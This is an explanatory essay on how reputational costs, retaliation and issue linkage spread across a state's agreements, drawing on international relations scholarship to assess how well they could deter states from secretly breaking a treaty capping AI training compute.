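# Reputational costs of breaking one treaty across a state's other agreements, and their weight in deterring AI treaty violations

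## What a reputational cost is and where it enters an AI treaty

When a government breaks an international agreement, other governments may trust its promises less, including those on other matters. Scholars of international relations and law call the resulting loss to the state a reputational cost. They disagree about how large this loss is and how far it spreads, and most of their evidence comes from trade, debt, alliances and arms control. This disagreement matters for proposed treaties to limit artificial intelligence, because such treaties would need some way to deter cheating.

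Suppose two rival powers and a number of smaller states agree to cap the computing power used to train any single AI system. One power secretly trains systems far beyond the cap. Its rival's intelligence service finds the data centre, and the rival publishes the evidence and stops observing the cap. Within weeks the treaty has ended for everyone. What has the cheating state lost besides the treaty?

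The United States and China have no binding limit on frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. Their September 2026 summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. The two governments did announce a dialogue on AI risks in September, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. UDN's Chinese-language report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* put the next round of the dialogue on 27 November. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, though no written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control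 of military SI*.

### Three losses

The cheating state in the imagined case first loses the benefits of the treaty it broke. Its rival no longer holds back, and the state can no longer learn about the rival's laboratories through inspections. It would lose these benefits even if nobody thought any worse of it, because the treaty has ended.

The violator may also suffer retaliation, which is punishment by the injured party for the breach itself, such as sanctions or the expulsion of diplomats. Retaliation does not depend on a change of belief either. A government that had expected cheating from the start could retaliate just as hard as one surprised by the breach.

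A reputational cost arises when states that have seen a treaty violation trust the violator's promises less, and therefore refuse it new agreements or demand stricter terms. These agreements may be in quite different issue areas, meaning fields of cooperation such as trade, security, human rights or the environment. A spillover is a loss of trust or cooperation in agreements other than the broken one.

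*Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (Downs and Jones, 2002) distinguishes the reputational costs of breaking a treaty from retaliation. In its terms, retaliation is whatever the victim does immediately after a breach, together with any punishment by the organisation that manages the agreement. Reputational costs are the consequences that follow as states revise their estimates of the violator's reliability. Those consequences lie mostly in the future and in other agreements, and they depend on states that the breach may not have hurt.

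Separating reputational costs from the victim's response has a practical purpose. Researchers who find states cooperating without a central enforcer tend to credit reputation, and then recommend more transparency so that news of violations travels further. If states were complying because they feared the victim's response, informing everyone else will not help. Under an AI treaty, likewise, sending inspection reports to a hundred governments strengthens deterrence through reputation only if some of those governments would treat the violator differently after reading them.

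A penalty in a different issue area from the breach may reflect linkage rather than reputation, meaning that states deliberately answer a breach of one agreement by withholding cooperation in another. Downs and Jones give the examples of sanctions against Iraq for violating its weapons inspection agreement with the United Nations, and of American threats to oppose China's entry into the World Trade Organization because of its human rights record. The states applying this pressure wanted to change Iraq's and China's behaviour, and had not concluded that either country would default on loans or ignore tariff schedules.

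Downs and Jones distinguish lost trust from deliberate pressure by looking at where other states cut back. A state that has lost trust cuts back where the violator's next broken promise would hurt that state most, whereas a state applying pressure chooses the area where the violator has most to lose. A neighbour that demands tougher inspections under a biological weapons accord is protecting itself, while a rival that cancels landing rights for the violator's airlines is applying pressure. A ban on chip exports would be hard to classify because it both hurts the violator and makes the next violation harder.

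### From breach to cost

Arms control specialists had considered the consequences of violations much earlier. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a study for the RAND Corporation, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a potential violator unless it also fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, posed the problem as a question in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961: after detection, what? His 1960 study listed four consequences of a detected evasion: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures by that country to restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, and military and political measures that go beyond such restoration. World opinion, from which Iklé expected little, is the closest of the four to a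 reputational cost, but it is not quite the same, because a government can deplore a breach without changing its estimate of whether the violator will honour a trade deal. The fourth consequence also involves beliefs about the violator. According to Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Iklé thought that a breach should dispel the injured party's doubts about the violator's aggressive intent, and that new military spending would follow.

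For a breach to end in a reputational cost, several things have to happen in order:

1. Others detect the breach, attribute it to the state and believe the evidence.
2. They change their beliefs about the violator.
3. Partners refuse other agreements or toughen the terms.
4. The violator values what it has lost.

For any one partner, the expected cost can be written as a product:

expected reputational cost = *p* × *b* × *r* × *V*

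Here *p* is the chance that a partner learns of the breach and believes it, *b* the chance that a partner who believes it then trusts the violator less, *r* the chance that a partner with less trust refuses an agreement or demands tougher terms, and *V* the value to the violator of what it loses as a result. With invented figures of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 for the three chances, the expected cost is 12 per cent of *V*. If any of the four terms is zero, so is the cost. The total cost is the sum over all partners. Most disputes about reputation are about *b* and *r*.

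Detection by the injured party is only part of the first step. The illegal data centre may belong to a company, and the government may say it did not know. Roberts, an analyst at the Institute for Defense Analyses, observed that chemical, biological and conventional arms control increasingly reaches into commercial activity, and that in biology the line between permitted and prohibited work is unclear. Bystanders also have to believe the accuser. In the 1980s the Reagan administration failed to build support for its "Yellow Rain" charges, which alleged that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. According to Roberts, many American allies concluded that the United States could not keep its evidence straight. He adds that some governments must find it more convenient to argue about evidence than to commit to penalties.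 An injured state may therefore be certain of a breach and retaliate in full, while most other governments remain unpersuaded and trust the violator as much as before.

The second step concerns a state's reputation for compliance, which is others' expectation, based on its past conduct, that it will keep its agreements. A breach damages this reputation only to the extent that it surprises observers, so those who already expected the state to exceed the cap will change their view little. How far the damage spreads depends on whether the reputation is general or segmented. A general reputation applies to all of a state's agreements, so secret AI training would count against the state in fisheries and finance too. A segmented reputation consists of separate expectations for different kinds of agreement, so the damage may go no further than arms control. Downs and Jones think that reputations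 are mostly segmented.

A first-order belief is what observers think of a state, and a second-order belief is what the state, or its public, thinks they think. Deterrence works through second-order beliefs because a government deciding whether to cheat has to act on its own guess about how observers would react. A government that wrongly expects little reaction will cheat and lose trust afterwards, while one that wrongly expects widespread distrust will hold back even though observers would not have penalized it.

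Distrust may also have no effect on policy. A partner can think the violator unreliable and still sign a trade agreement with it, because the market is large or the agreement would be easy to leave. Roberts noted that Middle Eastern members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took little interest in bringing North Korea back into compliance, and that East Asian states took little interest in Iraq. His examples concern enforcement and are not direct evidence about trust, but they suggest that governments are slow to give anything up in response to a breach that does not endanger them. A violator that depends little on agreements may also be little affected by losing them.

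### Resolve and lawful withdrawal

Reputation for compliance differs from reputation for resolve, which is others' expectation that a state will stand firm in a crisis. Most early formal work on reputation in economics, as Downs and Jones point out, dealt with a monopolist's ability to scare off smaller competitors, which is closer to resolve than to promise-keeping. Breaking an AI treaty could affect the two reputations in opposite ways, making a state look less reliable but perhaps more determined, because it ran a large risk for an advantage. A rival that let the breach pass would have broken no promise, but others might doubt that it would stand firm next time. Evidence that states lose credibility when they back down in crises therefore does not show that they lose it when they break treaties.

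Concealed breach also differs from lawful withdrawal. Arms control treaties commonly let a party leave after giving notice. Using such a clause shows that a government no longer finds the treaty worthwhile, and it gives partners time to adjust. If the government instead stays in and cheats, it shows that it will break its word when it thinks nobody can see, which should worry its partners in any agreement that is hard to monitor. Other states may resent both, so concern for its reputation gives a government that wants to escape the limits a reason to withdraw openly only to the extent that cheating would harm its reputation more.

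Whether the treaty survives also matters. Unilateral exit is one state's withdrawal from a multilateral treaty that still binds the others, while treaty collapse is when the treaty's limits end for all main parties after a violation. A small state could leave an AI treaty without causing its collapse, but if one of the two leading powers left or cheated, the other would be unlikely to stay bound for long.

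### Racing as the default penalty

The injured power has a strong motive to drop the limits at once, because it may fear that the violator will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its terms on all rivals. Whether AI could give any state such a lead is uncertain, but a government that thinks it possible will not wait for a tribunal to rule while its rival trains larger systems. It can go back to open racing without a court ruling, a coalition or a vote. Racing is therefore the default penalty for cheating when a treaty provides no other, although some published drafts of AI treaties do contain penalty clauses.

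Iklé classed this penalty as a restorative measure, one that returns both sides to the situation without a treaty, and he doubted that such measures would deter much. A cheater who escapes detection gets ahead, and one who is caught is back where it would have been anyway, or, in the phrase Roberts quotes from him, "heads you lose, tails we're even". With AI the violator might do better than even, since it would keep whatever it had learned from the forbidden training. A state that expects to win an open race has even less to fear from the treaty's collapse. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, said after the September summit that the United States leads in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, as VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reported. A government that thinks an unrestrained race could end in disaster for itself would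 see collapse as a heavy penalty, but it also has less reason to cheat in the first place.

The penalty would deter more if the injured party could credibly promise never to restore the treaty. Game theorists call this the grim strategy, and in principle it can outweigh any temporary gain from cheating if states care enough about the future. Downs and Jones find few if any cases in which states have punished a violator by ending a treaty and refusing to enter a similar one. One explanation they consider uses the example of oil producers that have agreed to limit output. One of them overproduces, and the others abandon the limits. Later the offender points out that it has already lost more than it gained, and that everyone is losing money and would do better to restore the limits. The others have every reason to accept, and a violator who foresees this will not take the original threat very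 seriously. Downs and Jones prefer a different explanation, that governments want mild penalties because they expect to need some leeway themselves. An AI treaty might be restored for the same reason as the oil limits, unless one side had by then built a lead that it saw no reason to bargain away.

A reputational cost would come on top of all this, with the advantage that a loss of trust in other agreements falls mainly on the violator, whereas the treaty's collapse also hurts the injured party. The weight of this cost depends on what the cheating government expects to happen next. If it is confident of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, it will care little about the trust of states to which it could soon dictate terms, and its *V* in the product above is close to zero. If it thinks the race may well produce no winner, it must expect to need loans, markets and allies for many more years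 from governments that know it cheated.

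## What theory says one broken treaty reveals about others

A bank or trading partner that learns a government has built a secret data centre must decide whether the news affects its own dealings with that government. Those who believe in a general reputation think it does, because the same government stands behind all its promises. Critics reply that a breach is evidence only about agreements that resemble the broken one. The two sides disagree about *b*, the chance that a partner who believes the evidence then trusts the violator less, in the formula for expected reputational cost.

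### The case for a general reputation

Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) was an early and influential attempt to explain why states cooperate with no authority above them. In passages that Downs and Jones quote, Keohane argued that self-interested governments may follow rules against their short-term interests, partly to avoid retaliation and partly to protect their reputations. Abram and Antonia Chayes, in *The New Sovereignty* (1995), thought that reputation could matter as much as direct retaliation. They wrote that a member of an international organisation that breaks a commitment looks less reliable as a partner and risks the benefits of membership.

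Downs and Jones found no detailed defence in this literature of the idea that a state has one reputation for everything, so they considered two possible defences and found both weak. The first is that a breach reveals something fundamental about the state, such as its leaders' ideology or its geopolitical position. If that were so, a state should keep all its agreements about equally often, but states do not. The second is that a state cultivates a good reputation as part of its grand strategy. But a strategic state may choose to be more reliable in some fields than in others, and its partners would be foolish to ignore the difference.

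The legal scholar Andrew Guzman offered a fuller argument in *How International Law Works* (2008). In a critical essay on the book, *The limits of reputation on compliance* (2009), the law professor Rachel Brewster describes states in his account as putting up their reputations as collateral. A state with a good reputation gets more in return for its promises. Brewster's later article *Pricing Compliance* (2013) gives an example. If one state honours its trade concessions 90 per cent of the time and another 80 per cent, the first state's concessions are worth more, other things being equal.

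Guzman compared the reputational damage from a breach to ripples on a lake, which are strongest at the point of impact and weaken with distance. According to Brewster, he expected the damage to reach other fields because a state that breaks one obligation probably gives less weight to the future on many issues. Most agreements require a state to accept burdens now in return for later benefits, so an impatient government is a risky partner in nearly all of them.

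He also expected reputation to work well where retaliation works badly. If one country emits more than a climate treaty allows, the others cannot punish it by polluting more without harming themselves. Trusting the violator less does them no harm, and many states can do it at once. An AI treaty would face the same difficulty with retaliation, since a state that resumed racing in response to a violation would also hurt itself.

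### Which agreements a breach bears on

Downs and Jones start from the reasons states break agreements. The cost of complying with an agreement rises and falls, and the more a state benefits from the agreement, the larger the increase it can absorb. A state that gains 10 units a year from an agreement may comply while doing so costs 6, but break it when a recession or a rebellion pushes the cost to 12. It would keep an agreement worth 30 through the same shock.

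They therefore argue that a partner in a different agreement should revise its beliefs only if two conditions hold. The partner's agreement must be subject to the same or similar swings in compliance costs as the broken one (the cost condition), and the violator must value it no more than the broken one (the value condition).

Suppose that a state breaks agreement A when the cost of complying, *c*, exceeds the value of the agreement, *v*<sub>A</sub>, and that the same cost applies to agreement B. If the state has broken A, then *c* is greater than *v*<sub>A</sub>. If B is worth no more than A, *c* must also be greater than *v*<sub>B</sub>, so B is at risk too. If B is worth more than A, the state may or may not break it. If B has a separate cost that varies independently, the breach of A provides no information about B, whatever B is worth.

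On the cost condition, Downs and Jones use the Chayeses' account of treaty violations to argue against the idea of a general reputation. The Chayeses thought that most violations come from ambiguous wording, limited capacity to comply, or unforeseen social and economic changes, and that few come from calculated exploitation. These causes vary from one agreement to the next. A mild recession might affect a state's human rights record in one way, its loan repayments in another and its compliance with a pesticide agreement in a third. The United States, with its long borders and heavy traffic, has a far harder time policing the convention on trade in endangered species than Switzerland does. Its military allies therefore learn very little about its reliability when it fails to stop smuggled wildlife.

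An episode in Haiti illustrates the value condition. When a few members of the Haitian security forces turned back American troops trying to land at Port-au-Prince on a United Nations mission, an American policymaker lamented the blow to his country's credibility. Downs and Jones point out that Germany needed no reassurance about American protection, since German officials would never have thought that the United States valued the two commitments equally. Small states have more to learn from how a powerful partner treats others, because they can less easily assume that it values them more.

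New states are an exception because they have no record in separate fields. Their early partners have to generalise from whatever they see, and often test them on modest agreements before risking anything larger. Established states have had time to acquire several reputations. In Downs and Jones's example, staff in the UN Secretary-General's office knew that the United States was behind on its UN dues, NATO officials knew that it paid its NATO bills, and an average of the two records would have been of little use to either group.

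The two conditions give conflicting answers for an AI treaty. The leading powers would presumably sign one because they feared an uncontrolled race or a rival winning it, and few of their other agreements would matter as much to them. A state that broke a treaty it valued this much might also break any it valued less, including most of its commitments on trade, aid and the environment. On the value condition alone, the reputational damage could spread very widely.

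The cost condition, which concerns how hard an agreement is to honour, suggests that fewer agreements would be damaged. The cap is hard to honour because a state that observes it gives up a lead. It becomes much harder when a laboratory finds a promising new method or when intelligence suggests that a rival is ahead, but neither event makes a fishing quota or a bond payment harder to honour. The exposed agreements would be those in which the same events create the same temptation, such as limits on military AI or on the most advanced chips. Downs and Jones also think that major security shocks tend to affect trade agreements, so a general worsening of relations between the two powers could endanger their tariff deals along with the AI treaty. A third country's trade agreement with the violator might be unaffected.

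In Downs and Jones's argument, breaking a valued agreement is revealing because the state was willing to lose something it valued. Secrecy also weakens this inference, because a government that cheats in secret expects its rival to keep observing the cap until someone finds the data centre. It may therefore cheat on a treaty it values highly without being willing to lose it.

### Ordinary and extraordinary temptations

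Observers cannot read a government's intentions, but they can infer from its actions what kind of government it is. Suppose, using invented figures, that a reliable government breaks any given treaty 5 per cent of the time and an opportunist 40 per cent. Before the breach, observers think there is an 80 per cent chance that the government is reliable. They therefore see an 88 per cent chance that it will keep an agreement in another field (0.8 × 95 per cent plus 0.2 × 60 per cent).

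Suppose the government now breaks an ordinary treaty. Of every 100 governments that looked like this one beforehand, 4 of the 80 reliable ones and 8 of the 20 opportunists would have broken it. Since 4 of these 12 violators are reliable, the chance that this government is reliable falls from 80 per cent to about 33. Expected compliance with its other treaties falls from 88 per cent to about 72.

Suppose instead that the prize is so large that reliable governments break the treaty 60 per cent of the time and opportunists 70 per cent. Then 48 reliable governments and 14 opportunists break it. Reliable governments make up 77 per cent of the violators, compared with 80 per cent of all governments, and expected compliance elsewhere falls by only about a point, to 87 per cent. A breach that nearly every government would be tempted to commit reveals little about the one that commits it, because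 the size of the revision depends on the ratio between the two types' breach rates. An opportunist is eight times as likely as a reliable government to break the ordinary treaty, but only about 1.2 times as likely to break this one.

*Reputation and International Law* (Guzman 2006) reaches a similar result by a different argument. It replies to *The Limits of International Law*, in which Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner gave reputation almost no role in multilateral treaties. In Guzman's model, other states expect a state with a good reputation to comply as long as doing so costs it no more than some amount *X*, and a state with a bad reputation only up to a smaller amount *Y*. Suppose *X* is 50 and *Y* is 20. If complying would have cost 10, observers expected both states to comply, so a breach damages either state's reputation. At a cost of 35, a breach damages the good reputation but does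 not affect the bad one. At a cost of 500, observers expected both states to break the treaty, so neither loses reputation. Guzman accepts this consequence and gives the example of a state in civil war that neglects an environmental treaty because parts of the country are too dangerous for its officials.

If AI could bring a decisive strategic advantage, what any state gives up by observing a cap might far exceed *X*. Reputational concerns would then do least to deter violations of an AI treaty when the incentive to cheat was greatest.

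The conclusion depends on observers agreeing that a reliable government would have been strongly tempted to break the treaty. Many may doubt that AI offers so large a gain, or may think that a reliable government would have resisted the temptation. If they believe that reliable governments break the treaty 20 per cent of the time and opportunists still 70 per cent, expected compliance with the violator's other agreements falls to about 79 per cent. A violator therefore has an interest in persuading others that any government in its position would have done the same.

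How a government cheated may also count against it. An elaborate deception takes years of false declarations, front companies and misled inspectors, and shows that a government can lie to its partners for a long time. Suppose that every opportunist that breaks the AI treaty hides the breach this way, but only a quarter of the reliable violators do, while the rest exceed the cap openly or with little disguise. Of the 62 violators, 12 reliable governments and 14 opportunists would then have built a hidden programme. Observers who learn of such a deception would put the chance that the government is reliable at 46 per cent.

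| What observers learn | Chance that the government is reliable | Expected compliance elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 80% | 88% |
| It broke an ordinary treaty | 33% | 72% |
| It broke a treaty with an enormous prize | 77% | 87% |
| It broke the same treaty and hid the breach elaborately | 46% | 76% |

Concealment restores most of the reputational cost in this example because reliable governments mostly avoid it, but in practice they may not. A government that wants a lead over its rival has to hide the work, since an open breach would set off the race at once. If reliable violators hide their programmes as often as opportunists do, the deception adds no information and the estimate goes back to 87 per cent. Years of deceit do reveal something about a state if an honest government with the same fears could have given notice and withdrawn lawfully without endangering itself. But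 even a government that dislikes lying might have hidden its programme if the notice period would have given its rival the lead.

All these calculations assume a general reputation, so a government that is an opportunist about AI is also an opportunist about trade. Reputations can instead be partly separate across issues. If a trading partner thinks there is one chance in four that the government's type carries over from AI to trade, and otherwise keeps its old opinion, an ordinary breach lowers its estimate from 88 per cent to 84 instead of 72. For the breach with the enormous prize and no evidence of elaborate concealment, the estimate changes by about a quarter of a percentage point.

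Partners might also divide agreements by how much is at stake. Downs and Jones describe a model by the economist Joel Sobel in which a player earns trust while little is at stake and exploits it when the stakes are high. After an AI breach, observers who suspected this strategy would trust the violator's large promises less but its small ones as much as before. For the same reason, a potential violator's good record on low-stakes agreements, such as fisheries treaties, should do little to reassure them before any breach.

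### Short horizons and changes of government

Brewster mainly criticizes Guzman's book for treating the state as a single, very long-lived person, when the decision to comply belongs to governments that leave office. Suppose a country that breaches a treaty loses one unit of trade benefits every year forever, and each year of delay reduces the present value of a benefit by about 5 per cent. The loss is worth 20 units today, but a government that looks only two years ahead counts about 1.9.

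How far ahead a government looks also changes while it is in office. Brewster suggests that an American president may care more about the country's reputation in the first year of a term than in a re-election year. Parties outlast their leaders, but they also have to win elections. A long tenure is weak evidence that a leader expected to stay in power. Gerhard Schröder governed Germany from 1998 to 2005, although most commentators expected him to lose in 2002. A dictator with firm support may plan for decades, while one facing an uprising may think only of the next few months.

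A leader's short time horizon can weaken both the deterrent against violating an AI treaty and the incentive to violate it. A leader who expects to leave office in three years, and expects inspectors to take five to find a hidden data centre, can expect the reputational damage to fall on a successor. Any benefits that took more than three years to arrive would also go to the successor.

Guzman gave a partial answer in an earlier essay, where he wrote that reputation, like every other influence on a state, acts at the margin and puts "a thumb on the scale in favor of compliance". This refutes the charge, which Goldsmith and Posner had come close to making, that reputation is worthless because other motives often outweigh it. It leaves open how much influence reputation has, and Brewster argues that thinking of the state as a person makes that influence seem greater than it is.

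Observers also know that governments change. Brewster considers the charge that the Bush administration damaged America's reputation by violating the Geneva Conventions at Guantánamo Bay, and asks how hard the damage would be to repair. If observers blame the administration, a new president with different views can repair it fairly easily. If they blame the electorate, voters have to choose more moderate leaders repeatedly to repair it. If they blame the constitution for giving any president so much freedom in wartime, the damage may last until the system changes or successive presidents build a long record of restraint. In that case the reputation belongs most fully to the state, but a president deciding whether to comply can do almost nothing to change it and so has less reason to try.

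A new government might quickly restore the state's reputation if it uncovered its predecessor's secret training programme, closed it and invited inspectors in, provided observers had blamed the predecessor. If the same party or security services remained in charge, observers would have less reason to distinguish the new government's conduct from its predecessor's.

Brewster's other objection is that a breach may indicate only that the government wants different policies, whereas Guzman expected it to indicate that the state puts less weight on the future in general. If a Green party wins an election, the country may become less likely to keep a trade agreement that restricts environmental regulation and more likely to keep its environmental treaties. A breach of the trade agreement would then be good news for the country's partners in the environmental treaties. Similarly, a government that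 breaks an AI cap because it fears a rival may become a more dependable ally to other states that fear the same rival.

In his 2006 essay, Guzman argued that segmentation makes reputation weaker in some fields and stronger in others. If only America's trade record affects its reputation in trade, each breach of a trade agreement damages that reputation more than it would damage a general one. The United States would guard its trade reputation carefully, but would neglect its environmental reputation if it expected little from future environmental agreements. By the same logic, breaking an AI treaty would most harm a state's credibility in the next AI treaty, and good conduct in other fields would not offset that harm.

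Even a violator that needed another AI treaty might face little risk of exclusion. Brewster argues that threatening to shut violators out is self-defeating when a treaty needs wide membership, as climate agreements and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty do. Complying states would harm the climate further if they left violators out of the next agreement or made it harder for them to join. A second AI treaty would be nearly useless without one of the two leading powers, so the injured power would want the violator back. It could still demand tougher inspections, which, unlike exclusion, would strengthen the new treaty. For a bad reputation to hurt the violator more than that, distrust has to spread to agreements in which partners can do without the violator. Brewster thinks Guzman's book doesn't explain how it would spread.

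She also doubts that Guzman's theory can be tested. When the Bush administration raised steel tariffs in 2002 in breach of World Trade Organization rules, one could say that it had shown contempt for all international agreements, or that it had changed expectations only about politically sensitive industries such as steel, textiles and farming. Guzman's theory allows either account. Her criticism is fair when applied to the metaphor of ripples, which does not specify how fast they fade. The model in his 2006 essay is easier to test, because it predicts that an expected breach will damage a state's reputation less than a surprising one. Researchers could test that prediction if they measured other states' expectations before the breach. Guzman called for quantitative work of this general kind and conceded that the understanding of reputation was still "primitive".

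### Remedies that excuse a breach

Most legal scholars assume that courts and formal penalties add to the reputational cost of breaking a treaty. A tribunal settles whether a breach took place, which governments could otherwise dispute for years, and announces the result publicly. In *Pricing Compliance*, Brewster argues that a formal remedy can also reduce the reputational cost by changing what observers think the treaty requires.

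She relies on the legal scholar Robert Cooter's distinction between sanctions and prices. A sanction aims to stop the conduct, so it grows if the offender persists or acts deliberately. A price reflects the harm done and allows the conduct when the gain exceeds the harm. For example, someone who pays a fine for dumping waste has done wrong, while someone who pays a fee has bought permission to dump it. If a treaty only requires a state to compensate others for the harm, or lets them withdraw equivalent benefits from then on, observers may come to see the treaty as offering a choice between complying and paying. In that case, a state that pays has kept the bargain, and its reputation suffers less.

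Paying damages can also help a state's reputation directly. No official can make a sovereign state pay, so a government that accepts an adverse ruling and pays has shown some willingness to cooperate. Its response may affect its reputation more than the ruling did. Brewster argues that a state that breaks the rules and accepts the remedy loses less reputation than it would have under a treaty with no remedy. She does not say that the loss disappears, and she allows that a severe enough remedy can make observers take the obligation more seriously.

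In *Crowding In*, whose abstract Public Citizen posted on its blog, Scott Baker and Albert Choi find that legal and reputational sanctions can substitute for each other and can also reinforce each other. They study a long-term relationship between two parties, where litigation costs money and lost trust can prevent worthwhile trades, so the result may apply only loosely to governments that no court can compel.

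For an AI treaty, the wording of the penalty could matter as much as its size. If a state that exceeded the cap on computing power had to give up an equal amount the following year, other governments might come to regard overruns as borrowing, and a state that repaid would keep much of its reputation. A penalty would look more like a sanction if it made the violator delete the forbidden system, grew with every month of the breach and was heavier for deliberate concealment.

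Renewed racing, the default penalty, is in some ways like a price for breaking the treaty, because it releases the other side from its future obligations but takes back nothing the violator has gained. On Brewster's reasoning, if a treaty has no other penalty, observers might think that a party may abandon the cap whenever it is ready to race. A secret violator would find it hard to benefit from that view, however, because Brewster's argument applies only to states that accept the penalty, and the violator hid its data centre to avoid the penalty.

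### Allies and rivals

Observers may draw different conclusions from the same breach. In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), a study of crises before the First World War, Jonathan Mercer argued that people attribute conduct they dislike to the other side's character and conduct they like to its circumstances. When an adversary stands firm, leaders conclude that it is resolute by nature. When it backs down, they attribute this to the situation and do not expect it to back down next time. When an ally backs down, they blame its character, but when it stands firm, they credit its circumstances. Standing firm can therefore improve a state's reputation for resolve with its adversaries and leave it unchanged with its allies.

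Mercer's argument concerns resolve and needs adjusting before it applies to broken promises. If an American government secretly exceeded an AI cap, the Chinese government would find this unwelcome and would probably treat it as proof of bad faith. Some American allies might be quietly relieved that the United States was ahead, and attribute the breach to the pressure it faced. If China broke the cap, the same allies would probably blame its character. Neutral governments would have less reason to welcome or resent a breach, so their judgement might depend most on the evidence.

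Downs and Jones agree with Mercer that states have several reputations, some of them contradictory, and that observers judge by the particular situation or by their own history with a state. Mercer took such findings as a challenge to game theory, but Downs and Jones think they count only against models in which all actors are alike. Some of the difference between allies and rivals can arise without bias, because the two start from different opinions. In the example above, an observer who thought the government 80 per cent likely to be reliable lowered its estimate of compliance by 16 points after an ordinary breach. A rival that began at 20 per cent would lower its estimate by only 6 points, from 67 to 61, because it expected little in the first place. A close ally that began at 98 per cent would lower its estimate by 4 points, from 94 to 90. Most of the lost trust would be among governments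 that had been neither very confident nor very suspicious.

A treaty violation may make a rival more afraid of the violator even if it reveals little about the violator's reliability. *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, an article in the *Washington University Global Studies Law Review*, objects to measuring reputational costs only by the treaties that a violator can no longer join, because international law might then seem powerless in matters of security. It proposes that violations serve as focal points, events that lead many states to identify the same country as a threat. Governments that saw a secret AI programme this way might move closer to the injured power or spend more on their own defence, while still trusting the violator to pay its debts.

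## When punishment through other agreements can deter a breach

Partners can use linkage to punish a violator in other agreements even if they trust it no less than before. Two governments that have a fisheries treaty and a customs treaty might announce in advance that a breach of either will end both. World Trade Organization rules allow something similar. Limão (2002) notes in *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies* that Ecuador won permission to ignore its intellectual property obligations towards the European Union in retaliation for the Union's banana policy. The banana dispute gave Ecuador no particular reason to doubt that the Union would respect patents.

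### Pooling temptations and losses

No authority above states can make them comply, so a treaty lasts only while each party expects to lose more by breaking it than it would gain. Call the one-time gain from cheating *g* and the yearly value of cooperation *c*, and let δ be the weight a government gives next year compared with this one. If cheating ends the treaty for good, the cheater loses *c* in every later year. Seen from today, those losses come to *c*δ + *c*δ² + *c*δ³ and so on, which adds up to *c*·δ/(1 − δ). The treaty therefore holds if

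*g* ≤ *c* · δ/(1 − δ)

If δ is 0.9, the multiplier δ/(1 − δ) is 9, so a government complies as long as it would gain no more than nine times the treaty's yearly value by cheating.

In an invented example, treaties A and B are each worth 1 a year to a state, or 9 today. Cheating on A gains the state 12, so that treaty fails. Cheating on B gains only 2, so that treaty holds with 7 to spare. If the partners will end both treaties when a state breaks either, a state that cheats on one will cheat on both, for a total gain of 14. But it would then lose both treaties, which are worth 18 today, so it keeps both.

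| Arrangement | Gain from cheating | Value of what the cheater loses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 12 | 9 | Fails |
| B alone | 2 | 9 | Holds |
| A and B linked | 14 | 18 | Both hold |
| A and B linked, after A's gain rises to 100 | 102 | 18 | Both fail |

The logic comes from the economics of price-fixing. In *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, Bernheim and Whinston (1990) examined when competing in several markets makes it easier for firms to keep prices high. Thomas (1998), in *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information*, illustrates their argument with numbers. Two firms share a market at the monopoly price, and either can take the whole market for one period by undercutting the other, after which prices collapse. Each firm will keep its price high if δ, the weight it gives to next period's profit relative to this period's, is at least 0.5. In a second market,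 the firms meet half as often, so the weight on the next meeting is δ² and δ must be at least 0.707. If undercutting in one market starts a price war in both, a δ of 0.618 is enough to keep prices high in both. Firms with a δ of 0.65 could therefore fix prices in the second market only by linking it to the first.

Bernheim and Whinston's irrelevance result holds that linking identical markets achieves nothing, and the same is true of treaties. A state that broke two copies of treaty A would gain 24 and lose 18, so the pair would fail to deter a breach, just as one copy does. Linkage helps only if one of the agreements has slack, meaning that the state would lose more by breaking it than it would gain.

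The last row of the table, where cheating on A gains 100, has no such remedy. The state breaks A despite the link and also loses B, which would have survived by itself. Each treaty like B contributes 7 units of slack and A falls short by 91, so the partners would have to link thirteen such treaties to A to deter the breach. A large power may well have thirteen valuable agreements, but most will be with different countries, and all of those countries would have to be willing to end theirs.

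Whether B must collapse when A does depends on how rigidly the two treaties are linked. Limão proves that, in his model, the option of punishing across issues never leaves governments worse off, because they can still enforce anything they could have enforced separately. Governments that knew breaking A offered a gain of 100 would not link B to it. The danger is that the gain grows after they have linked the treaties, perhaps because of a new technology. They could unlink them then, but if everyone expects them to do so whenever the temptation is large, the link will not deter the breaches that most need deterring.

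Impatience has the same effect as a larger prize. If δ falls to 0.8, the multiplier is only 4. Breaking the linked treaties then brings a gain of 14 and a loss of 8, so they fail. B alone would still hold, because breaking it would bring a gain of 2 and a loss of 4. The short-sighted governments that worried Brewster could therefore break a sound agreement because their predecessors had linked it to a fragile one.

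### What the easier agreement gives up

The terms of treaty B are fixed in this example, so using its slack has no downside as long as the link works. Limão considers governments that can choose how much to cooperate, where lower tariffs or higher environmental taxes mean more cooperation. If the two policies don't affect each other, like car tariffs and whaling rules, linkage strengthens cooperation on the issue that is harder to enforce and weakens it on the easier one.

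Suppose that two countries can just sustain free trade, but cannot sustain environmental taxes as high as both would like. A very small tariff does almost no harm, and it reduces what either country could gain by cheating on trade. If the two agreements are linked, the countries can use the spare enforcement power to support a higher environmental tax, whose benefit exceeds the tariff's harm. Both countries gain overall, though their consumers pay more for imports. Limão thinks tariffs are probably easier to enforce than environmental taxes, since countries can deny an outsider their tariff cuts but not the benefit of their lower emissions.

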